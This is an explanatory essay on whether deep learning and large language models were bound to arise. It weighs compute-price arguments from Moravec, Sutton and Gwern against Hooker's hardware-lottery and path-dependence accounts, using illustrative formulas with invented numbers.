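# How contingent the rise of deep learning and language models was

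## The events, and what it means to call them contingent

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It has been the main method of artificial intelligence since about 2012, and its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers had already built working neural networks in the 1950s, and by 1986 researchers had a good method for training deep ones.

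People have interpreted this long wait in opposite ways. Some think the technology was bound to arrive once computers became cheap enough. Others think its rise was contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise had a particular person, firm or event been missing. In their view, a few stubborn researchers, a maker of video-game chips and one enormous collection of labeled photographs happened to come together. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the technology works and of the main events, and a more precise definition of "inevitable" than the everyday one.

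### How a neural network learns

The building block is the artificial neuron, a small mathematical function. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A network arranges many neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A network that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. How well it does this depends on the values of its weights, also called parameters. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

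Training is the process of adjusting the weights. The computer runs the network on an image of a two, compares the output with the right answer and sums up the mismatch in one number, the error E. Then it works out, for every weight w, how fast the error changes as that weight changes. This rate is the gradient, ∂E/∂w. Each weight moves a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

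Repeat this over thousands or billions of examples and the network becomes accurate.

The gradients for weights in the middle layers are hard to find because a change there reaches the output along many paths. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the last layer first, then works backward one layer at a time using the chain rule of calculus. To find a middle neuron's effect on the error, it multiplies the neuron's effect on each neuron it feeds by that neuron's effect on the error, then adds the products. A single backward sweep yields all the gradients with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network each time would take 60,000 reruns to make one adjustment to a network with 60,000 weights.

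Even with backpropagation, training takes a lot of arithmetic. Researchers call the amount of calculation used in training "compute" and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Processing an example takes at least a few operations per weight, so the total grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of examples times the number of passes through the data. Making the network and the data each ten times larger therefore takes about a hundred times as much compute.

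Larger networks need more data because a network with millions of weights can memorize a few thousand pictures and then fail on new ones. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares two networks of similar design. The first, a document-reading network that the computer scientist Yann LeCun described in 1998 while at Bell Labs, had 60,000 weights. The second, which started the boom in 2012, had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network that large, and gathering enough labeled images before web search and online piecework would have been extremely expensive.

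Text was also scarce. In the 1970s, IBM's speech researchers wanted English sentences for a non-neural statistical model. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, their best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself against antitrust suits.

### From the perceptron to ChatGPT

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, publicly demonstrated the perceptron in 1958. His machine, funded by the US military, connected a 400-pixel camera to a single layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that having only one layer of weights greatly limits the patterns such a machine can recognize. More layers would have removed the limit, but nobody had an efficient way to train them. Neural networks lost their standing among AI researchers in the 1970s and had vanished from the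 field's textbooks by the 1980s.

AI as a whole was growing fast during this period, though popular histories often describe it as a winter for the entire field. *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the main special interest group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the darkest years. The field had dropped connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units that learn, in favor of programs that follow hand-written rules.

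The revival of neural networks came from outside the field, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature* in 1986. The paper reported that when a network was trained with backpropagation, the units in its middle came to represent useful features of the task without anyone designing them. Others had found the basic idea of backpropagation earlier, but this paper spread it. LeCun used the method to read handwriting, and at one point in the 1990s his system was reading more than a tenth of all the checks deposited in the United States. But the networks of the time failed on larger and more complicated images. Many researchers moved on to mathematically neater techniques such as support vector machines, and by 2008 a computer science student at Princeton could come away from a lecture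 believing that neural networks were a backwater.

Neural networks and AI as a whole rose and declined at different times. Neural network research declined in the 1970s while AI grew. In the early 1990s, neural networks were fashionable while attendance at AI conferences was falling from its 1986 peak. The booms and busts of AI as a whole are therefore a poor guide to how much support neural network research had at any given time.

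In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet image recognition contest with AlexNet, a deep network trained on graphics chips. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates every position in a text to every other. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that Sutskever had helped found, used that design for its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT to the public in 2022.

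### Four questions inside "inevitable"

Historians who agree on all of these dates can still disagree about whether the outcome was inevitable, because the word "inevitable" covers four different questions.

One question is whether the technology would have come at all. Without a deadline this is hardly worth asking, since almost any machine that physics permits may turn up eventually. Adding a deadline such as "by 2050" or "within a century" makes it a real question, but also nearly turns it into the question of when the technology would have come. The date matters in itself, because a technology can be "inevitable" whether it is delayed by two years or by thirty, and thirty years is most of a working life.

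The order in which technologies arrived is a separate question from when they arrived. Capable language models came after the web had made a vast amount of human writing available, and before anyone could run a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, which researchers call whole brain emulation. If the order had been different, each technology would have arrived in a different world, even if all of them still appeared. A technology's form, meaning who builds it and with what aims, is another separate question. A defense ministry, a group of universities and an advertising company could train much the same network and do very different things with it.

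Philosophers of science have argued over a related question, whether successful science could have reached different results. Kinzel, in *State of the field*, reports Yemima Ben-Menahem's definition, under which a process is contingent if similar beginnings lead to different kinds of ending, and inevitable if different beginnings lead to the same kind. The same history can be insensitive to its starting conditions on one question and very sensitive to them on another. For example, it might take an enormous disturbance to prevent deep learning altogether, but only a small one to change which company got there first.

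*Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin, 2013) takes the other distinction from the philosopher John Beatty. An outcome may be contingent *per se*, meaning that the same starting point could produce different results, or contingent *upon* some earlier factor, meaning that changing the factor would change the result even if nothing in history were random. Claims about AI are nearly always of the second kind, such as claims about what would have changed without Hinton or the chipmaker Nvidia.

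Martin adds that even a convinced inevitabilist accepts a good deal of this. If the Bragg family, who founded X-ray crystallography, had gone into sheep shearing, the discovery of DNA's structure would have happened differently, and an inevitabilist can accept that. So showing that someone else might have trained the first great image recognizer, or trained it later, does not refute someone who claims only that deep learning was bound to come. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy takes roughly this mixed position on technology in general. He expects timing, sequence and details to be open to influence, while the major paradigms tend to appear eventually.

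### Measuring the delay

For the question of when, simple arithmetic helps. Suppose a result needs n prerequisites, and these become available at dates t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The result cannot appear before the last of them, so at the earliest it arrives at

T = max(t₁, …, tₙ)

Now remove whoever supplied prerequisite i, and let the next available substitute supply it at the later date tᵢ′. The counterfactual delay, meaning how much later the result arrives without that contributor, is

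Dᵢ = max(tᵢ′, latest of the other dates) − T

Take an imaginary machine that needs a training method, a fast chip and a large dataset. All the dates here are invented.

| Prerequisite | Actual date | Date of substitute | Machine then arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 2000 | 2006 | 2010 | none |
| Fast chip | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | none |
| Dataset | 2010 | 2011 | 2011 | 1 year |

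The inventor of the method was six years ahead of the competition but made no difference to the date, because the method couldn't be used until the dataset existed. The person who assembled the dataset was one year ahead and brought the date forward by a year. As long as the substitute comes later than the original, the formula shortens to the larger of zero and tᵢ′ − T, so losing the original causes a delay only if the substitute would have been ready later than T. If nobody else had found the training method until 2015, losing its inventor would have caused a delay of five years.

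Delays calculated this way cannot simply be added together. If both the inventor (whose substitute arrives in 2015) and the maker of the dataset are removed, the machine arrives five years late, although the separate delays sum to six. Accounts of deep learning that add up the years of progress credited to each pioneer therefore count some years twice.

The formula has a serious weakness, which is that it treats the prerequisites as independent when they affect one another. Cheap computing helps people find methods, because a researcher who can train a network in an afternoon will try far more designs in a year than one who waits a month for each run. In the example, 2015 might be the right date for a substitute method if computers had stayed as slow as they were in 2000. With fast chips on sale from 2008, somebody might well have found it by 2011, which would reduce the inventor's contribution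 from five years to one. Assuming independence can also make a contribution look too small. If people start collecting the dataset only once they see what the fast chip can do, and need two years to finish, then a chip that comes a year late also delays the dataset by a year. The absence of the chip's maker, which seemed to cause no delay, then causes a delay of a year. Overall, assuming independence tends to overrate the inventors of methods and underrate whatever made computing cheap.

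A smaller problem is that taking the maximum implies that every prerequisite is strictly necessary. In practice, extra compute can often make up for a clumsy method, so the result still appears on time but costs more. The formula also leaves out the form the result takes, so two histories with the same T can differ in everything the public would notice.

### Evidence about a history that did not happen

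The answer depends on tᵢ′, a date that nobody observed. Kinzel doubts that the historical record can settle such disputes, because either side can always find a way to reject the other's case studies. That doubt is reasonable for the broad question of whether physics could have been utterly different. How long a particular substitute would have taken is a narrower question, and several kinds of evidence limit the plausible answers.

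Near-simultaneous rivals are the most familiar kind. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961, adding that the phenomenon was itself a multiple discovery. The law professor Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, saying that two or more teams working separately invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from laboratory accidents.

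Lists like these show that rivals exist, but not how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives estimates of the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies that someone else gets the result first on about 2.5% of research projects, and a near-complete record of work on protein structures gives 2.9%. Suppose the chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea is a constant 2 to 3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or 67% to 54%. More people pursue ideas that are obviously important, and if the chance for those is 10% a year, the chance that nobody has published after twenty years is 12%.

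Those figures explain how Lemley's claim and the low rates can both be right. On Clancy's account, the fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are trying to make them. Neural networks around 2008 look much like that, but language models after ChatGPT plainly do not, so the same reasoning gives very different answers for different years.

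Even better evidence comes from communities that could not read each other's work. When the Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians, their subjects diverged. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on it. Deep learning offers no such evidence, because the groups that kept it going in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano all knew of one another.

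Known substitutes are easier to study. Before the transformer, the main neural network for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers can measure how much worse it does than a transformer given the same compute. Side-by-side tests like this give strong evidence, but the evidence is weak for an alternative that has only been proposed.

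Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). A field cannot change that quickly unless many researchers already have the chips, the data and much of the skill. But the imitators, unlike the pioneers, knew that the approach worked. The speed of imitation is therefore good evidence of when the technical prerequisites were in place, but weak evidence of when a second team would have bet on neural networks without that knowledge.

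Lastly, something can become possible years before anyone does it. For AlexNet, backpropagation reached a wide audience in 1986; Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to general programming, in 2006; and the ImageNet pictures were ready in 2009. The formula gives the latest of these dates, 2009, but Krizhevsky trained his network in 2011 and 2012. Hardware explains some of the delay if the chips of 2009 were too slow for the job; otherwise, someone could have done it sooner.

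## The view that cheaper computing made deep learning inevitable

The simplest reason to think deep learning was inevitable is that computing got cheaper year after year, regardless of who was working on neural networks. On this view, the falling price determined when deep learning arrived, and someone was going to succeed once experiments became cheap enough.

### A forecast from the price of computing

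Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put dates to this idea long before anyone could check them. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a comparable job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

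1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec then estimated the date from the trend in computing power for a given price. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. An AI program of 1998 had about 500 MIPS and needed 200,000 times more, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, or about 2033 at one every two years. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used estimates of the brain's processing power to make a case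 for superhuman AI by about 2033.

The price part of Moravec's forecast has held up well. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, at $1,599. It does about 80 trillion simple calculations a second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. This comparison slightly favors the forecast, because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions. A graphics card reaches such speeds only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, which is what neural networks need.

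Moravec's forecasts of what the machines would do were less accurate. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American*, he expected robots with roughly the mind of a lizard to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage by 2010, and robots with human intelligence by 2040. Shops in 2010 sold robot vacuum cleaners, but no general household robot. Machines learned to converse before they could do general housework, though he had placed conversation among the last abilities they would master. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange with critics including the economist Robin Hanson, he also said that learning systems more specialized than neural networks seemed much superior for robots. So his record is good evidence that the price of computing sets the pace of AI progress, but not that neural networks in particular had to win.

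Moravec also offered a reason for the long wait. Computing got about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he rated as barely the power of an insect. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of his book, explains that the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their programs sped up only after 1990, when budgets could shrink no further.

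### Why general methods lose before they win

Moravec noticed that cheap computing also changes which methods work best. At around 10 MIPS, the best programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for the parts of each letter. Past 100 MIPS, programs that learned the letters from examples worked better.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing had beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed. In his view, building in what they know about chess or speech is the quickest way to improve within a single project, but over a slightly longer period the extra computing brings much larger gains.

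Suppose, for illustration, that hand-built knowledge improves results as much as a hundredfold increase in computing, and that the price of computing halves every 18 months. The general method then catches up after 6.6 halvings, or about ten years. Most grants and doctorates are shorter than that, so almost everyone who chooses the general method at the start will still be behind when others judge their work.

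Sutton's cases are computer chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997; the board game Go, where the same thing happened some 20 years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s; and computer vision. These cases are real, but he chose them because computing won. They also aren't specific to neural networks. Search won at chess without a neural network, and for decades the winning method in speech was the hidden Markov model, a statistical technique that Sutton counts as a success of the same kind. He also writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", a clause that leaves out who found the means and how long it took to find.

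### Gwern's trap

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, gives the most complete version of this view in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, drafted in 2019. He had ignored neural networks himself and wanted to know whether that had been a mistake or bad luck. He describes a trap that could be escaped only with cheap hardware.

The argument starts from Sutton's point that when computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building in prior knowledge. General methods, which would gain the most from scale, look worst then, and nobody can see their advantage because nobody can run them at scale.

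Poor results then attract little money and few researchers, which keeps the results poor. Advocates can't break this cycle by argument. They can point to the brain as proof that networks of simple units can think, but artificial networks resemble the brain only crudely, and a promise that computers will be fast enough in 2010 or 2030 sounds like wishful thinking.

Gwern accepts that anyone who already knew the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on a supercomputer years earlier. But people could find those techniques only by running many failed prototypes, and no one would lend a supercomputer to a field known for failure. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human while physicists needed it for simulations.

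Once trials were so cheap that a single graphics chip was enough both to run the failed ones and to set a record, researchers no longer needed anyone's approval to experiment. Gwern estimates in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that AlexNet ran on a machine that cost perhaps $1,500, including two graphics cards at about $500 each. AlexNet's record then justified larger datasets and larger budgets. This explains why progress looked so sudden. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known the techniques from the start, they would have seen a gradual rise from the 1980s on.

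Gwern concludes from this that earlier ideas would have made little difference. Introducing convolution, which reuses one small set of weights at every position in an image, to neural networks in the 1970s, before LeCun did, would have sped up progress only a little. If backpropagation had been available in the 1950s, there would have been almost nothing to train with it. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers and make very deep networks trainable, appeared in the 1980s to no effect, and researchers reinvented them in 2015. In terms of the delay formula, he is saying that cheap computing was the last prerequisite to arrive, so the absence of any one inventor would have caused almost no delay.

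That step is weaker than the others. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of a history of US military research funding, repeats Hinton's reasons why neural networks failed in the 1980s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and the networks had the wrong starting weights and the wrong activation function f in each neuron. The fixes for the last two are ideas that a researcher can now implement in a few lines of code. It isn't clear that anyone could have found them using the small networks of the time, since the problems they solve are much milder in shallow networks. But if someone could have, fewer expensive trials would have been left to run later, and the date of deep learning's rise would have changed.

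The same review covers the closest thing to an experiment on the trap. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program, which paid for parallel computers and for AI to run on them. The planners wanted expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules, to process 12,000 rules a second. The fast hardware arrived, but the expert systems couldn't use it. Gwern concludes from this that the time was not ripe, whatever officials did. The program does show that money and hardware are not enough, but because it focused on rule-based systems, it is weak evidence about what $1 billion would have done for neural networks.

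The parallel machines of that period were also less useful than their raw speed suggests. In 1992, Moravec tried to fit one of his robot programs onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS. This supports Gwern's view, because learning programs could make less use of big computers than a list of supercomputers implies.

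### Who pays for the trials

Gwern's argument makes the arrival of deep learning depend on the price of an experiment, and that price is only one side of a comparison. Suppose that success takes N trials, that each costs c at today's prices, that the people willing to try have a total budget B, and that computing halves in price every h years. They must then wait

T = h × log₂(N × c / B)

In a hypothetical example, a group with a total budget of $100,000 needs to run 1,000 trials that cost $100,000 each, and the price of computing halves every 18 months. The trials must become a thousand times cheaper, which takes about ten halvings, or 15 years. With ten times the budget, the group would wait only about ten years. Choosing its experiments well enough to need only 100 trials would save the same five years.

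The logarithm is the formula's strongest support for the inevitability view. Because the price of computing falls exponentially for everyone, even enormous differences in money or talent change the timing by only a few years. But five years is still a long delay for a technology moving this fast, and B and N depend on people's decisions. The delay also depends on h, the time the price takes to halve. If h is two and a half years, a tenfold difference in funding changes the timing by more than eight years.

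In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace, not fire most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with $100,000 of computing a year each reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million machines have enough computing power in year 14. He doubted that the ten would succeed, because discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still left out the number of trials, their cost, and how that number varies with the number of researchers. Without those, nobody can say how much a particular group of people contributed.

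Moravec's forecasts of when computers would match the brain's power changed a great deal depending on who he thought would pay. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he expected an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program to reach brain-like computing power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for funding on the scale of the weapons laboratories and a date about 20 years away. By the mid-1980s he had given up on both and was waiting for a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. Part of the shift came from a tenfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power, and the rest from the lack of a sponsor.

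The formula also does not account for the hardware the trials run on. Moravec's curve tracked general-purpose computers, and he suspected that the advantage of special-purpose chips might be short-lived. The chips that made deep learning practical came from the video-game market, which served different customers and had developed separately from AI research.

### Overhang and catching up

Gwern's story ends with a hardware overhang, roughly in the sense that enough computing power exists for a capability but nobody has yet used it that way. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for the case where enough hardware already exists to run many copies of a powerful AI by the time someone writes the software for it.

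A hardware overhang makes eventual success look very likely, since the reward for trying keeps growing. But it also means the hardware was ready before the result came, so something else determined the date.

Gwern's strong version of the scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behavior will emerge. If that is right, few further ideas are necessary, which should support the inevitability view. But GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, far more than a student with two graphics cards could afford. A cheap trial had meant that image recognition research no longer depended on its sponsors, but no such trial was possible for language models of this size. Gwern acknowledged in 2020 that "the limiting factor here is less hardware than human". He thought Google's laboratories had the chips, budgets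 and staff but lacked the conviction. He quotes Sutskever making the same point, though Sutskever had a stake in it.

By 2022 he had a reply, arguing in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that delays due to individuals or a bad economy "aren't too bad", because the field makes them up later as long as hardware keeps improving. A war that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories would be different, since it would stop that improvement. On this account, a person's absence can delay a result but doesn't change where the field stands a few years later.

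Other technologies give this view little support. Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then jumped back to its old trend (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, 2023). He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely rose from 1939 until jet-powered cars began breaking it in 1963, and even then it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

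Heninger was studying bans and wars, though, and nobody banned neural networks. Optical cables, a case he set aside, are a closer comparison. Their progress paused because the next generation needed three changes to work at once, and once engineers had all three, performance caught up with the old trend. Deep learning may have been like that. But optical cables are one favorable case from a search that found mostly slower recoveries, so the claim that a delayed technology catches up with its old trend is plausible for AI but far from established.

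### What would count against it

The view risks being able to explain any outcome. If neural networks had succeeded in 1995, its supporters could have said that computing had become cheap enough by then, and if they had succeeded in 2025, that the trap had held until then. This objection does not apply to Moravec, who named a quantity and a date in advance. Gwern, looking back, could not name a graph for neural networks that he should have believed in the 1990s, and he knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

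Researchers could test this view by training networks with today's methods on the computing budget of a 1990s laboratory. Good results would refute Gwern only if the techniques behind them were few and researchers could have found them on the small machines they already had, because then a lack of ideas, not the price of experiments, held the field back. Gwern already expects today's methods to give good results on old supercomputers at least.

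The time between the first affordable chip that could do the job and its first use for that purpose also bears on this view. Gwern's account is consistent with a few years of failed attempts, but not with a long stretch in which trials were cheap, the data existed and hardly anyone tried. Such a stretch would mean that the date depended on who was willing to try.

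## The view that it depended on particular people, firms and accidents

People who see the rise of deep learning as contingent argue that if hardly anyone was willing to try neural networks once the chips and data were ready, the few who did mattered a great deal. They think several unlikely things had to happen together, and that a small change could have delayed deep learning for years or put another method in its place.

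### Several unlikely links

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, credits the boom to three people who each went against the opinion of their own field. Hinton promoted neural networks for decades while most researchers ignored them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent heavily on CUDA, which opened the company's graphics chips to general programming, although investors saw little market for it. Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, built the image dataset ImageNet after a mentor told her she had taken the idea much too far. The three had no common plan, and Huang wasn't thinking about neural networks when he created CUDA, while Li was hardly thinking about them when she built ImageNet.

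AlexNet needed all three contributions, so it can't have been more likely than the least likely of them. If the contributions were independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose that five things had to be in place by 2012: an active group of neural network researchers, programmable graphics chips, a huge collection of pictures, a cheap way to label them, and a contest that the field would notice. Give each an invented probability of 70%:

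0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step was more likely than not, but the chance of all of them happening was only about one in six. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the same reasoning in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), where she applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to computer science. The principle, named after Tolstoy's novel, is that success requires many things to go right, so one missing factor is enough to doom a marriage or a research idea.

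Multiplying the probabilities is correct but easy to misuse, because any event becomes less likely as its description becomes more detailed. The chance that a student in Toronto would train this exact network on two graphics cards of this exact model was tiny, but so is the chance of any particular poker hand. The relevant chance is that somebody would make neural networks convincing, which could have happened in many ways.

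Substitutes also raise the odds quickly. If each of the five links has one independent substitute, also 70% likely to hold, the chain breaks at that link only when the link and its substitute both fail, which happens 9% of the time. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.91⁵, or 62%. With two substitutes per link, it holds 87% of the time.

More than one team could build a deep network that won computer vision contests. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) points out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, all before the ImageNet result. Those wins changed far fewer minds, however, so it is less clear that another network would have had the same effect on the field.

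The links weren't independent either, since cheap computing and the growth of the web made several of them more likely at once. Suppose each link has a 95% chance in half of all possible histories, where conditions are good, and a 45% chance in the other half. The average is still 70%, but the whole chain now holds about 40% of the time.

Finally, the 17% applies only to 2012. If each link still missing then had a 20% chance of turning up each year, there would be an 85% chance that all five were in place by 2022. The argument from unlikely links therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the date could have been different than to the claim that deep learning might never have come.

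Lee documents the skepticism well, partly from Li's own recollections. That skepticism is good evidence that few people were trying, but it doesn't show how long the next person would have taken. Without that figure, nobody can quantify how contingent any of the links was.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker focuses mostly on what happens to an idea while something it needs is missing. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea can also lose because it doesn't suit the available tools. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when they could build with vacuum tubes from radio and radar.

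On her account, neural networks lost because of the success of the general-purpose processor, or CPU. For decades chipmakers could count on fitting twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. The next ordinary processor might overtake a specialized chip, so few companies tried to design one. But a CPU works through its instructions largely one after another, even though the calculations in a layer of a neural network could all happen at once, and it fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. Researchers could therefore train only small networks, and the field took the poor results as evidence against the idea itself.

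Software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages that handle logical expressions well and suited programs built from hand-written rules. Neural network researchers mostly had to write their own code in lower-level languages. Most of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s were also designed for logic programming. According to Hooker, the main algorithms of deep learning were in place by 1989, and she calls the long wait that followed "the lost decades".

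Hooker's most striking evidence is that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips. But she overstates her case when she writes that training deep networks on CPUs simply wasn't possible, since Google did it, though at a price that few others could pay. The wrong hardware made each experiment expensive, which is the same problem that Gwern described. Hooker and Gwern agree that the hardware wasn't ready, but they differ over whether its arrival was part of a dependable trend or, as she puts it, "a hardware fluke".

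Hooker thinks the lottery is still running. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already make money, which in practice means making matrix multiplication fast. Her example is capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on the graphics chips and specialized accelerators that modern research depends on. People who believe in capsule networks today lack suitable hardware, much as people who believed in neural networks did in 1990. Hooker asks how many other ideas look like failures only because the right machine doesn't exist.

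Her evidence for this is weaker, as she partly concedes. It is hard to find out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Babbage's computer and neural networks were both eventually revived, so they are examples of delay, not permanent loss. Ideas that were never revived leave no record of what they could have done, so we can't learn from history how common they are.

One reply to Hooker comes from physics. Any machine that learns must use energy to move information, and the methods that succeed are the ones that fit the machine's physical limits. Graphics chips calculate much faster than they fetch numbers from memory, and they work best on large, full tables of numbers, so networks trained on them are dense and process many examples at a time. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to learn from a single stream of experience, so its connections are sparse, its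 neurons fire slowly, and it reuses the same circuits. The reply holds that both still train a huge and fairly unstructured network to predict what comes next. If so, the general method would have succeeded on any suitable hardware, and only its outward form was a matter of luck.

Brains and artificial networks often end up representing what they see in similar ways, which gives this some support. Nobody has a good explanation for the similarity, though, so it is hard to say how much it proves. Much of Hooker's argument is also compatible with the reply, which includes the concession that chips closer to the brain's design form a separate branch of technology that engineers have hardly explored. The reply doesn't explain timing either, because a method that fits the laws of physics perfectly can still be held back for 30 years by the lack of a suitable chip.

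Another reply is that deep learning won because it produced better results. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two researchers at Google DeepMind, describe this argument on the blog Computer Architecture Today but don't accept it. If the methods that make the best use of more computing always win, as Sutton argued, then deep learning "won fair and square", and having everyone improve the same kind of chip only speeds things up. They argue that chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialized chips for them. After a few rounds, better results on the standard hardware no longer prove that a method is better in general.

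Their objection applies much less to 2012. Deep learning's first great success came on cards that Nvidia had designed for games, and nobody had adapted them to deep learning. Anyone working on support vector machines could buy the same cards. Hooker can still call the fit between the cards and deep learning lucky, but that claim is weaker if another cheap chip with the same strengths was coming.

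### How a small lead becomes permanent

Economists use the theory of path dependence to explain why a method that wins by luck often keeps its position, even though it could lose it if researchers kept comparing it with its rivals on equal terms. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, took the standard keyboard layout as his example. Typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, training became cheaper as more people learned the same layout, and retraining everyone later would have been expensive. Railways show the same pattern, according to the reference article *Path Dependence*, because a track gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

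Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a mathematical model of the idea in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. He showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse this.

In a simple model of this kind, with invented numbers, researchers enter a field one at a time, in random order, and choose method A or method B. Half prefer A by 10 points, and half prefer B by 10 points. Each earlier adopter adds one point to a method's value by bringing tools, colleagues and funding. At first, everyone follows their own preference, so the lead changes at random. But once one method is 11 adopters ahead, everyone chooses it, including those who prefer the other. A method reaches that lead after 121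 choices on average, and chance alone decides which one does.

Now suppose method A is better than method B by 4 points for everyone. A then needs a lead of only 7 to win for good, while B needs a lead of 15. B still wins 7 times out of 22, or about 32% of the time. If A is better by more than 10 points, everyone picks it from the start and luck plays no part.

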